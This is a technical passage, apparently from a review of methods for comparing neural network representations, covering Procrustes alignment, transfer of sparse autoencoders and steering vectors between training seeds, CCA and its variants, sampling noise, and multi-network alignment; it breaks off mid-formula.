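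The distances and angles that a rotation preserves can be enough to identify individual inputs. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared language models that were each trained on a single language. Without alignment, using an input's activations in one model to find its translation in another succeeded 0.2% of the time. After one rotation, it succeeded 88.7% of the time, averaged over 72 ordered language pairs, and the mean squared error fell from 2.258 to 0.689. Unrestricted linear maps with a shift lowered the error further, to 0.439, but retrieved fewer correct matches. A later section discusses this trade-off.

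In some networks, restricting the map to a rotation loses very little accuracy. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Csiszárik and colleagues, in which Procrustes aligned the later layers of convolutional networks trained from different seeds as accurately as a general linear map.

But a rotation cannot undo the unequal stretching in the tripled copy or align networks in which different features overlap. In an MLP layer, a rotation can match a neuron with a clear meaning to a linear combination of hundreds of others, and the fit can still score 1.

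The fit also gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, so Q can map many rare features to the wrong directions while barely changing the score. SAEs are meant to find rare features, so moving an SAE between networks is a harder test of a rotation than the Procrustes score.

### One SAE, many seeds

McCann ran this test on two kinds of transformer. The smaller is a toy model that tracks nested brackets of three types, with 104,448 weights and a 64-dimensional residual stream. One group of five seeds shared frozen input and output weights, and a second group shared nothing. The larger models were nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a public language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

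For each kind of model, McCann trained an SAE on one seed and applied it to the other seeds' activations, first directly and then after a Procrustes rotation. McCann scored the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for predicting the mean every time. McCann also compared each latent's activations on the two seeds, input by input.

| | Toy, shared input and output weights | Toy, nothing shared | Pythia-70m |
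|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance before rotation | negative at every internal site | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of latents before rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | not reported | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of latents after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | not reported | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The ranges are across recording sites. A value of −2.11 means the squared error was more than three times the variance of the activations. On Pythia, recovery was best in the middle layers and worst before the first layer. Once the activations were stored, the Pythia comparison took about five minutes on a consumer graphics card, while training the SAEs took about three hours.

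The recovery is large and occurred in two quite different models, which would be very unlikely if activations were organised in unrelated ways across seeds. McCann does not mention testing the rotations on held-out inputs, but there were far more data than adjustable angles, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

It is less clear what the recovery shows about individual features. As a baseline, McCann fed the toy's SAE random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the SAE reconstructed it with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. McCann cites this to show how badly direct transfer fails, since the SAE reconstructed noise better than a sibling network's activations. But the noise contains no bracket features, and its scores nearly equal those of the rotated activations, so most of the recovered score can come from aligning the directions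 of greatest variance. Because the rotation was fitted on matched inputs, the recovery does indicate that these directions respond to the same inputs in both networks, but it doesn't show whether latent 300 detects the same thing in both.

This problem is worse in language models when a few directions have enormous activations, a case that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines. If those directions hold 95% of the variance, an SAE that reproduces only them scores 0.95.

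The correlations between latents measure individual features more directly, and they are much weaker. On Pythia they averaged between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, depending on the site, and the share of latents with correlations above 0.5 ranged from 15% to 51%. McCann concludes that rotation accounts for all but a small part of the difference between seeds. That fits the explained variance, but even a correlation of 0.44 corresponds to only 19% of the variance in a latent's activation, so by this measure most of the difference remains.

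Networks can also compute similar activations in different ways. McCann measured how much each of the toy model's ten components (eight attention heads and two MLP layers) mattered by replacing its output with its average. The effects in the first seed correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with those in the other seeds, even after their weights were aligned. A rotation compares the layers' activations, but the networks may still divide the computation differently among their components.

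### The puzzle of the matching decoders

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each seed and paired the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, without rotation. On Pythia, at least 99% of latents at the intermediate layers had a partner with a cosine above 0.5, and the mean cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann interprets this to mean that the decoders are aligned but the encoders read from a rotated frame.

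That is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the networks. A decoder direction is written in the coordinates of the network it reconstructs. If network 2 stores a feature in a rotated position, the decoder direction for that feature should rotate with it. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and its randomly rotated version is typically about 0.04. Searching a whole dictionary for the best partner raises this to roughly

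$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{512}},$$

where M is the number of latents. The result is 0.18 for 4,096 latents and 0.19 for 16,384. Two networks with identical features and a random relative rotation should thus produce cosines near 0.2, far below 0.9.

One explanation would be that the SAEs began from the same random dictionary and their decoders hardly moved. Two untrained SAEs with the same starting dictionary have cosines of exactly 1, whatever networks they are attached to. A dictionary of 4,096 random directions can reconstruct any vector in 512 dimensions, so the decoders could stay near their starting points while the encoders adapted. This would explain why McCann found that the decoders matched but the encoders did not transfer. It would also help explain why the toy SAE reconstructs Gaussian noise so well. The Pythia data set was also small, at 65,536 tokens for both training and evaluation.

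McCann does not report how the SAEs were initialised, so this is a hypothesis. Two other studies make it more credible. The research group EleutherAI trained two SAEs from different seeds on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160m. Only 53% of latents had a partner in the other SAE with a cosine above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. This criterion is stricter than McCann's, but matches should also have been easier to find because both SAEs were trained on the same network.

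*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) probably provides an example of SAEs trained from a shared starting point. It retrained SAEs for eight layers of PaliGemma 2, an image-and-text model, with a different seed and data order. Latents with the same number in the two runs had a mean decoder cosine of 0.93, and over 99.5% of latents had their best match at their own number. Latent numbering is arbitrary, so we wouldn't expect separately initialised dictionaries to line up this way. Counting same-numbered matches among McCann's SAEs would be a quick check of the hypothesis, and retraining them from different starting dictionaries would settle it.

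The reconstruction results do not depend on whether the decoders stayed close to random directions, because they use one SAE at a time. But if the decoders did, the latents were poor estimates of features, and successful transfer would reveal little about which features the seeds share. McCann's advice on measurement also needs correcting, because it treats high decoder cosine as necessary for two networks to share features. If the networks differ by a random rotation, the cosines should be low even for shared features until someone applies the rotation.

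### Is the rotation uniformly random?

McCann also claims that Q is a random rotation drawn from the uniform distribution over all rotations of the space, called Haar measure. There is good reason to expect something like this, because if the starting weights favour no direction and training treats all directions alike, every rotated version of a trained network is equally likely. But Adam does not treat all directions alike, and McCann trained the toy with a variant of it.

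The first piece of evidence is the distance between Q and the identity matrix, which follows from the trace:

$$\|Q-I\|^2=2D-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q).$$

For 512 dimensions, a random rotation has an expected distance of about √1024 = 32.00, and the Pythia rotations averaged 31.99. This means only that the diagonal of Q averages almost zero, so column 7 in one network has, on average, no relation to column 7 in the other. McCann also fitted a rotation between an early and a late checkpoint of a single Pythia run and found a distance of 16.81. That corresponds to an average diagonal entry of 0.72, so most coordinates had largely kept their direction, although McCann describes the distance as about half the difference between seeds. The result comes from a single pair of checkpoints at one layer, and McCann marks it as the most doubtful part of the work.

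The second piece of evidence comes from the eigenvalues of Q, which give the angles by which Q rotates the space. McCann compared them with the eigenvalues of random rotations using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two distributions differ. The test detected no difference, with p ≈ 1.000 for all 56 combinations of seed pair and recording site.

A highly regular matrix would pass both tests. One example is the map that moves every unit one place along and the last unit to the front. Its diagonal is all zeros, so its distance from the identity is exactly 32, and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the circle, which is almost what the random distribution predicts. McCann separately searched for the nearest simple reordering and found it at a distance of 29.6, about as close as a search would get to a random matrix. That rules out this example, but the same shift in another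 coordinate system would have the same eigenvalues and need not be close to any reordering. A claim of uniform randomness needs evidence about both how far the map turns the space and which directions it turns into which, and eigenvalues show only the first.

The p-values are also weaker evidence than they appear. The test assumes independent observations, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel each other, so they spread out more evenly than independent points would. Testing each matrix separately, as McCann did, does not remove this dependence. Almost any evenly spread set of eigenvalues would give a p-value near 1.

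As *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) points out, the data determine a Procrustes fit only on the subspace that the activations span. If the activations vary along only 100 of 512 directions, the remaining 412 singular values of XᵀY are zero, and the corresponding columns of U and V can be any vectors that complete an orthonormal basis. The software's choice of these vectors doesn't affect the score. When the singular values are tiny but not zero, sampling noise determines the vectors. In both cases, much of Q can look random regardless of how the two networks are related.

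This probably affects the Pythia results. In a LessWrong summary of the study, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann describes the activations before the first layer as nearly rank-deficient, meaning they vary along few directions. Much of Q is therefore arbitrary at that site, yet it passed the eigenvalue test by as wide a margin as at the other sites. The test evidently cannot distinguish a rotation that the data determine from one that the software filled in. It would be better to fit Q separately on two halves of the inputs and test only the directions on which the two fits agree.

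Other work gives some reason to doubt that the rotation is fully random. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared language models' own axes with the best rotated axes on 16 sets of features. The rotated axes matched the features better, and one rotation fitted to all 16 sets did about as well as a separate rotation for each. But the paper describes the original axes as partially canonical, and if some axes have the same meaning in separately trained models, the rotation between those models cannot be uniformly random. McCann has specifically invited scrutiny of the claim that the rotation is random. A researcher who wants to transfer an SAE has to fit Q either way, so the question matters little in practice.

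### Steering after rotation remains a prediction

McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before using them in another model, but tested only unrotated vectors. McCann built each vector from the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs, then added it unchanged to the models trained from other seeds.

In the toy models with shared input and output weights, a vector that shifted the model's count of open brackets worked almost as well in other seeds as in its own. A second vector, which suppressed the signal for an invalid sequence, needed about four times the dose. A third, meant to amplify the signal for closing brackets, had no effect on its own seed at a low dose but reduced accuracy in the others by 0.183. McCann attributes the first result to the shared output weights, which fix some directions across seeds.

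McCann tested three vectors on the Pythia seeds, which share no weights. The vectors were for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, each built from 20 sentences per class. All three changed the predictions of other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of their own seed. McCann calls this inverted transfer and describes it as steering in the opposite direction, but the measurements do not support that description. McCann measured the change as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and shows only how far a model's output probabilities have moved, so it cannot be used to distinguish a reversed effect from a large disturbance of some other kind. If the seeds differed by a random rotation, we would not expect a reversal either, because in 512 dimensions such a rotation makes a vector nearly perpendicular to its counterpart. The unrotated vector should then act much like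 a random one, but McCann reports no comparison with random vectors.

The results show that an unrotated steering vector is unsafe to reuse in a model trained from another seed, but not that rotation fixes the problem. The LessWrong summary lists that improvement among its predictions. One more experiment on the same Pythia models could test it. If rotation works, the rotated vector should shift the second model's outputs towards the intended sentiment about as much as a vector built from that model's own activations, and clearly more than a random vector of the same length.

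## Finding shared directions: canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can undo the stretching that no rotation could undo in the tripled copy, whose Procrustes score was 0.87. It finds a weighted sum of units in each network so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, then finds a second pair of sums, and so on. Stretching a unit doesn't affect the correlations, because its weight can shrink to compensate.

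### Whitening, then a rotation

Let X and Y be centred activation matrices with N matched rows. If a and b are lists of weights for the units of the two networks, Xa and Yb each hold one number per input, and their correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{a^{\top}X^{\top}Yb}{\sqrt{a^{\top}X^{\top}Xa}\,\sqrt{b^{\top}Y^{\top}Yb}} .$$

The denominator is awkward because it depends on how the units in each network vary together. Whitening removes this dependence. Substitute a = (XᵀX)<sup>−1/2</sup>u and b = (YᵀY)<sup>−1/2</sup>v, as Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, do, and the correlation becomes

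$$\rho=\frac{u^{\top}Cv}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},\qquad C=(X^{\top}X)^{-1/2}X^{\top}Y(Y^{\top}Y)^{-1/2}.$$

C is the cross-product of the two whitened matrices, and its singular value decomposition, C = UΣVᵀ, solves the problem. The diagonal entries of Σ are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, in decreasing order. There are as many of them as there are units in the narrower network. The columns of U and V are the matching directions in whitened coordinates. Multiplying U by (XᵀX)<sup>−1/2</sup> and V by (YᵀY)<sup>−1/2</sup> gives the weights on the original units. Each weighted sum is uncorrelated with the others from the same network.

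The Procrustes solution also came from the singular value decomposition of a cross-product, and Williams and colleagues show that CCA is the same problem with whitened matrices. If both networks have D units, each whitened matrix has length √D, so its Procrustes score is

$$\frac{\rho_1+\dots+\rho_D}{\sqrt{D}\,\sqrt{D}},$$

which is the mean canonical correlation.

In the four-input example, whitening divides the columns of X by their lengths, √8 and √2. The rows become (0.71, 0), (−0.71, 0), (0, 0.71) and (0, −0.71). The tripled copy has columns of length √8 and √18, and whitening turns it into the same four rows. The other two copies become swapped and rotated versions of those rows. Both canonical correlations are therefore 1 for all three copies.

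The drawback of this tolerance is that a faint direction counts as much as a dominant one. Suppose we replace the second, fainter unit of X with one that separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4, with the same overall strength. The new unit is uncorrelated with both old ones, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. If we replace the stronger unit instead, the mean is again 0.5. Procrustes gives 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

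CCA and Procrustes can perform similarly in practice. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 image–caption pairs to map a vision model and a separately trained text model into a shared space. On a different collection of images and captions, the nearest neighbour was the correct match 21.5% of the time with CCA and 21.1% with a version of Procrustes.

### Dropping or down-weighting faint directions

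Two variants of CCA restore some of the information about size. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first reduces each matrix to the directions of greatest variance that together explain 99% of the total, then applies CCA to what remains and averages the correlations. Its appendix calculates the 99% by adding up singular values, but variance is proportional to their squares, so the method keeps more directions than a true 99% variance cut would.

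The SVCCA paper justified the method with two image classifiers trained from different seeds. Restricting a layer of 512 neurons to its first 25 SVCCA directions preserved nearly all of the network's accuracy without retraining. Choosing neurons at random, or the most active ones, required far more dimensions for similar accuracy.

The cut-off can change the score a great deal. In X, the first unit holds 80% of the variance, but in the tripled copy the second unit holds 69%. If we keep only enough directions to explain 60% of the variance, SVCCA compares the first unit of X with the second unit of the copy, and the score falls from 1 to 0. As with any use of PCA, the cut-off can also remove rare features.

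Morcos and colleagues proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which keeps every direction but weights it by how much of the original activations it accounts for:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|h_i\cdot x_j| .$$

Here h<sub>i</sub> is the i-th weighted sum in the first network, scaled to length 1, and x<sub>j</sub> is the column for that network's j-th unit. Because the weights come from only one network, swapping the networks can change the score. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the dot products and the correlations gives the share of the first network's variance that linear regression can predict from the second.

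| Altered copy of X | Procrustes | Mean CCA | SVCCA, 99% | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second unit tripled | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fainter unit replaced | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Stronger unit replaced | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

PWCCA can distinguish the loss of a strong unit from the loss of a faint one, but it still can't detect stretching. The canonical correlations between a representation and a stretched copy of it are all 1, so their weighted average is also 1.

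Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial layers of 200 neurons, in which some dimensions carried a shared signal and the rest carried fainter, unrelated noise. As the share of noise grew, the plain mean fell steeply, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA stayed fairly stable. This is a favourable test because the noise was deliberately made fainter than the signal. If a network stores something important in a faint direction, both SVCCA and PWCCA will give it too little weight.

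The choice of summary changes the result considerably. A tutorial from Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), preserved on notebook.community as *Introduction*, compares 500-unit layers from two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. It uses 10,000 images and, as a baseline, includes random noise of the same size.

| Summary | Two trained networks | Random noise |
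|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 500 correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the 20 largest | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA with 20 directions | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

Other studies average the squared correlations, as Klabunde and colleagues note. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) sums the Fisher z-transforms of the correlations, which turn 0.9 into 1.47 and 0.99 into 2.65 and have no upper limit. The sum heavily weights nearly perfect correlations and grows with the number of directions. Scores that summarize the correlations in different ways are therefore not comparable.

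When networks differ in width, all of these averages are also high if the wider layer contains the narrower one. If a 50-dimensional layer lies entirely within a 200-dimensional one, their mean correlation is 1, whether the other 150 dimensions hold noise or useful features. Raghu and colleagues use this example to argue for SVCCA's first step, which would discard the 150 dimensions if they held faint noise. But the average would still be 1 in both cases, so only the number of directions that SVCCA keeps would distinguish them.

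### Ridge regularisation

Whitening is fragile when a direction has almost no variance, because it magnifies whatever noise is there. Ridge regularisation limits this by adding a constant to every variance before the inversion. Williams and colleagues write the partly whitened matrix as

$$X\big((1-\alpha)X^{\top}X+\alpha I\big)^{-1/2}.$$

Setting α = 0 gives plain CCA, and setting α = 1 gives Procrustes, which depends only on the ordinary covariances between units. Values in between reduce the influence of low-variance directions gradually, without a cut-off.

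The effect of α depends on the scale of the activations. With α = 0.5, the tripled copy scores 0.996, almost the same as under plain CCA. If we divide all activations in both networks by 10, the same α gives 0.88, close to the Procrustes score. It therefore makes sense to standardise the overall scale before choosing α.

Kornblith and colleagues describe a similar path from CCA to centred kernel alignment (CKA). They weight a direction with variance λ by λ/(λ + κ), where κ is the added constant. With κ = 1, a variance of 100 gives a weight of 0.99 and a variance of 0.01 gives about 0.01. They advise against ridge CCA for exploratory comparisons, since the choice of κ makes it less clear what "similar" means, but they accept that a good κ improves a map's performance on new data. Someone who wants to transfer a probe therefore has good reason to use ridge CCA, and can choose κ on held-out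 inputs.

### When noise scores a perfect correlation

Kornblith and colleagues' strongest objection is that, with too few inputs, canonical correlation analysis finds perfect correlations even between unrelated networks. If each network has one unit and we record only two inputs, the two units correlate perfectly whatever they respond to, because a straight line passes through any two points. The same happens with more units. With 101 inputs, a unit's centred activations lie in a 100-dimensional space. If each network has 100 units with random activations, both sets of units span that whole space, and every canonical correlation is exactly 1.

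Their proof covers every measure that invertible linear maps leave unchanged, including CCA. If X and Y are matrices of the same size with N independent rows and at least N columns, we can add rows to each to make invertible square matrices X′ and Y′. The map A = X′<sup>−1</sup>Y′ is invertible and turns X′ into Y′, so it also turns X into Y. X and Y must therefore get the same score against any third network. Some convolutional layers have more units than their network had training images, so comparing them meaningfully would take more images than training did.

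The score is inflated well before it reaches that limit. If a network has D units, its columns cover D of the N − 1 dimensions, so they explain a D/(N − 1) share of a random column by chance. The largest correlations are much higher. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024), a review, describes the spread of the correlations with the Wachter distribution, which applies to large matrices of independent noise. For two networks of equal width, this distribution gives the following values.

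| Inputs per unit | Typical correlation from noise | Largest correlation from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The Google tutorial recommends five to ten times as many inputs as units. The table suggests that this is enough to avoid a perfect score, but too few for a correlation of 0.6 to be evidence of a shared feature. Tokens from the same document resemble each other, so 100,000 tokens provide less information than 100,000 independent inputs.

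Noise also distorts real correlations. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) simulates 8,000 samples of two data sets, with 1,000 and 1,500 variables, that share one true correlation of 0.7. At these sizes, theory predicts that noise alone produces correlations of up to about 0.72 and that the true one should appear as about 0.81. The true correlation stands out from the noise, but its estimate is too high, and the directions CCA finds for it are at an angle to the true ones. With ten inputs per unit and equal widths, a true correlation below about 0.33 does not stand out from the noise.

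Sample size probably explains much of CCA's poor performance in Kornblith and colleagues' best-known experiment. They trained ten copies of a small image network from different seeds and, for each layer, looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should have been the layer at the same position. Linear CKA found the correct layer 99.3% of the time and mean CCA 1.4%. Guessing among nine layers would succeed 11% of the time, and SVCCA and PWCCA did about as well, at 9.9% and 11.1%.

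If every filter at every position counts as a unit, the first layer has 16,384 units, so the 50,000 images provided only about three per unit. With so few images, a wide layer can fit almost any narrow one by chance. The search would then tend to pair layers of very different widths, which would explain how CCA could do worse than guessing. The same test on transformers, with layers of equal width and 75,804 tokens, supports this explanation. Mean CCA found the right layer 85–95% of the time and linear CKA 74–96%, depending on where the researchers recorded the activations. Ignoring the size of directions did little harm in this test, although CCA missed a regular difference in scale between attention and feed-forward layers that CKA detected.

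The simplest remedy is to use more inputs. At 100 inputs per column, a dictionary of 24,576 SAE latents would need about 2.5 million tokens. For convolutional layers, Raghu and colleagues count each image position as another input when they compare the same layer in two networks. This gives one column per filter and many more rows, though neighbouring positions are not independent.

Reducing the number of columns also helps. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) compares how a model that accepts both images and text represents the same words in two contexts, such as without an image and with a matching real image. It reduces each context's matrix to ten principal components before applying CCA. This nearly removes the noise problem, but the score then describes only those components.

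A third remedy is to measure the noise. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shuffles one network's inputs so that the rows no longer match, then uses the resulting scores to calibrate the score on matched rows. This is useful because the inflation depends on both the measure and the layer width. On unrelated data, mean CCA peaks when the width is close to the number of inputs, then falls as the layer gets wider because the average over all units includes more zeros. PWCCA stays near its maximum, and SVCCA hardly changes with width. But if the matched and shuffled rows both score 1, calibration cannot establish whether the networks are related.

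A high first correlation is weak evidence of shared directions on its own, because CCA selects the most favourable pair from a vast number of combinations. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) applied CCA to coordinates chosen at random from different language models. The first correlation was 0.667 on one set of inputs and 0.817 on another, but the mean correlations were only 0.222 and 0.233.

The most direct way to check an alignment is still to calculate the correlations on held-out inputs. Roschmann and colleagues' retrieval results hold up under this kind of held-out test. In a second experiment, they fitted CCA to 1,000 pairs of speech recordings and transcripts. Among about 2,600 new pairs, CCA found the right transcript for a recording 72.4% of the time, compared with 55.8% for a standard method that learns from matched and mismatched pairs.

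### A shared subspace with its own axes

With those precautions, CCA can measure how much linear content two networks share. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five image networks and found that wider networks were more similar to each other. They compared 128 randomly chosen filters at every width, so the result is not simply due to wider layers having more columns. Brown and colleagues found that the correlation between individually paired units hardly increased with width. The two findings are compatible if wider networks converge on the same subspace but divide it among their units differently.

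CCA recovers that subspace, but its axes need not be features of either network. In the four-input example, both correlations are 1, so any rotation of the whitened axes fits equally well, and the software may return the two original units or two mixtures of them. A similar problem arises in real networks when correlations are nearly equal, because a little noise can then change the axes completely.

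Even without ties, CCA may not recover the individual features, because its axes must be uncorrelated and real features are often correlated. Suppose both networks have one feature for French text and another for accented letters. The two tend to occur together, so CCA cannot return both. If one axis is the French feature, another can capture only the part of the accent feature that the French feature does not predict.

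In Raghu and colleagues' experiment, keeping the 100 neurons most relevant to the first 20 SVCCA directions did not preserve the accuracy those directions gave, which is some evidence that each direction mixes several neurons. Such mixing would be unsurprising even if every neuron had a clear meaning, because CCA does not favor directions aligned with individual neurons.

A weight vector a measures a shared signal in the activations, as a probe does, but adding a to the activations does not generally reproduce the change that accompanies that signal. The direction to add for steering is proportional to XᵀXa. In the tripled copy, the second unit varies more, so it has the smaller weight (0.24 against 0.35) but the longer steering direction (4.2 against 2.8).

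To map whole activations from the first network to the second, one can use

$$M=(X^{\top}X)^{-1/2}\,U\Sigma V^{\top}(Y^{\top}Y)^{1/2},$$

which is the ordinary least-squares regression of Y on X. Setting the small correlations in Σ to zero restricts the map to the shared subspace. A researcher can then look for features within that subspace, for example by training an SAE on the activations projected onto it.

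## Aligning three or more networks at once

Generalized Procrustes analysis (GPA) and generalized CCA (GCCA) align three or more networks by fitting one map from each network into a shared space. If each pair of networks has its own map instead, the number of maps grows quickly with the number of networks, and the maps can be inconsistent with each other. GPA allows only rotations and reflections, while GCCA allows any linear map.

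### Why pairwise maps contradict each other

Aligning every pair of M networks takes M(M − 1)/2 rotations, which is 45 for ten networks and 4,950 for a hundred. Linear regression takes twice as many maps, because the best map from A to B is generally not the inverse of the best map from B to A. Mapping each network to a shared space takes only ten maps for ten networks, and an eleventh network adds one map instead of ten.

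Maps fitted separately to each pair of networks can give inconsistent results when chained. Suppose the best rotation is 30 degrees from network A to network B, 40 degrees from B to C, and 65 degrees from A to C. Going from A to C through B gives a rotation of 70 degrees, 5 degrees more than the direct map. Each rotation is the best for its own pair, but the fitting doesn't force the three to be consistent. A set of maps is cycle-consistent if every route between two networks gives the same result.

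Rotations through a shared space always have this property. Let Q<sub>A</sub> rotate the activations of network A into the shared space, so that its transpose takes them back. An activation x that travels from A to C through B becomes

$$x\,Q_AQ_B^{\top}\,Q_BQ_C^{\top}=x\,Q_AQ_C^{\top}.$$

Following the map from A to B with the map from B to C gives the direct map from A to C, because the two steps through B cancel. *Multi-way Representation Alignment* (Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction to align up to 20 networks. Cycle consistency does not make the maps accurate, since three random rotations, one per network, would also satisfy it.

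### Rotating every network to a common average

GPA looks for the rotations that bring all the activation matrices as close as possible to a common matrix G:

$$\min_{Q_1,\dots,Q_M,\,G}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\|X_mQ_m-G\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_m^{\top}Q_m=I .$$

The matrices must have matched rows and equal widths, and researchers usually centre them and scale them to the same length first. As Sankaran (2021), in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, notes, the problem has no closed-form solution for many matrices. But each half of it is easy. If we knew G, finding each rotation would be an ordinary Procrustes problem, and if we knew the rotations, the best G would be the average of the rotated matrices. The algorithm alternates between the two:

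1. Take one network's activation matrix as the first G.
2. Rotate every network's matrix to G.
3. Replace G with the average of the rotated matrices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total squared distance stops falling.

No step can increase the total distance, so the algorithm converges, though not always to the best solution. Starting again from a different network is an easy way to check for a better one.

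Applied without rescaling to the four-input matrix X and its three altered copies, GPA undoes the swap and the 45-degree rotation exactly. The average has rows (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1.5) and (0, −1.5). All four networks coincide on inputs 1 and 2. On inputs 3 and 4, the tripled copy lies 1.5 from the average and the other three matrices lie 0.5 from it.

These distances show which inputs the networks represent differently. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, applied GPA to four image models and 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They then compared the image models with language models that processed the captions. The two kinds of model were up to twice as similar on the pictures closest to the average as on randomly chosen ones. When they fitted GPA to three image models, a picture's distance from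 the average correlated at 0.21 to 0.43 with its distance in the fourth model. Disagreement therefore depends partly on the picture, but most of the variation cannot be predicted this way.

Sankaran averaged the squared distances over whole matrices to measure how stable features are across repeated training runs. With enough training data, the runs often learned nearly the same subspace, even though their individual features did not correspond.

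The total squared distance to the average equals the sum of the squared distances between all pairs, divided by M. GPA therefore minimises this sum among cycle-consistent sets of rotations. A separate rotation for each pair must fit that pair at least as well on the data used for fitting. GPA can still do better on new inputs, because averaging cancels some of the noise in individual networks.

The axes of the shared space are arbitrary. Applying the same rotation to G and to every network's map changes none of the distances, so the individual columns of G have no special meaning. As with two networks, finding individual features takes a further step, such as training one SAE on the pooled activations. A later section covers other ways of training dictionaries jointly.

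### Multi-set CCA and its eigenvalues

GPA cannot undo the stretching in the tripled copy, for the same reason an ordinary rotation could not. Multi-set CCA can, but we first have to define agreement among more than two networks. If we take one weighted sum of units from each of three networks, the sums have three pairwise correlations, which we can combine into one number in several ways.

Paul Horst worked on extending canonical correlation to three or more sets of variables in 1961, and ten years later Jon Kettenring catalogued five criteria for doing so, two of them new. Karakasis and Saad (2026) explain in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* that all five give the same answer for two sets but diverge for three or more. *Learning Representations of Social Media Users* (2018) defines three of the criteria. The table compares a direction that two of three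 networks share strongly with one that all three share moderately.

| Criterion | Quantity to maximise | Correlations 0.9, 0 and 0 | Correlations 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMCOR | sum of the correlations | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| SSQCOR | sum of the squared correlations | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| MAX-VAR | largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix | 1.9 | 2 |

SSQCOR selects the strong pair, while the other two select the direction that all three networks share. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2016) note in *Scalable and Flexible Multiview MAX-VAR Canonical Correlation Analysis* that SUMCOR is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. MAX-VAR, which *Representation Learning for Words and Entities* (2019) credits to Carroll (1968), has an exact solution and is the usual choice.

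MAX-VAR looks for a shared matrix G that a linear map from each network can approximate:

$$\min_{W_1,\dots,W_M,\,G}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\|X_mW_m-G\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad G^{\top}G=I .$$

GPA constrains the maps, whereas MAX-VAR constrains G. Without the condition GᵀG = I, setting everything to zero would give a perfect fit.

For any fixed G, the best W<sub>m</sub> comes from linear regression, and the fitted values are P<sub>m</sub>G, where

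$$P_m=X_m(X_m^{\top}X_m)^{-1}X_m^{\top}.$$

P<sub>m</sub> is a projection matrix. It keeps the part of G that network m can reproduce and removes the rest. If G has K columns, the total error becomes

$$MK-\mathrm{tr}\Big(G^{\top}\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M}P_m\Big)G\Big).$$

The error is smallest when the columns of G are the K eigenvectors of the summed projection matrices with the largest eigenvalues.

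The eigenvalues show how widely the networks share each direction. For a column g, the eigenvalue is

$$\lambda=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|P_mg\|^2 ,$$

and each term is the share of g's variance that regression can predict from network m. An eigenvalue near M therefore marks a direction present in all M networks, while one near 1 typically marks a direction found in a single network.

For example, take X, its tripled copy, and the copy from the previous section in which a new unit replaces the fainter one.

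| Direction | Share predicted from X | From the tripled copy | From the copy with a replaced unit | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 against input 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Input 3 against input 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Inputs 1 and 2 against inputs 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Intermediate eigenvalues are ambiguous. With five networks, an eigenvalue of 2 could mean that two networks contain the direction fully or that four networks each predict half of its variance. The separate terms for each network distinguish these cases. As in CCA, tied eigenvalues leave the axes undetermined, so the columns of G need not be individual features.

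Noise raises the eigenvalues, as it raises the correlations in CCA. For two networks, the largest eigenvalue is 1 plus the largest canonical correlation. The formula for the largest correlation from noise extends to M unrelated networks of equal width:

$$\lambda_{\max}\approx 1+(M-2)p+2\sqrt{(M-1)\,p\,(1-p)} ,$$

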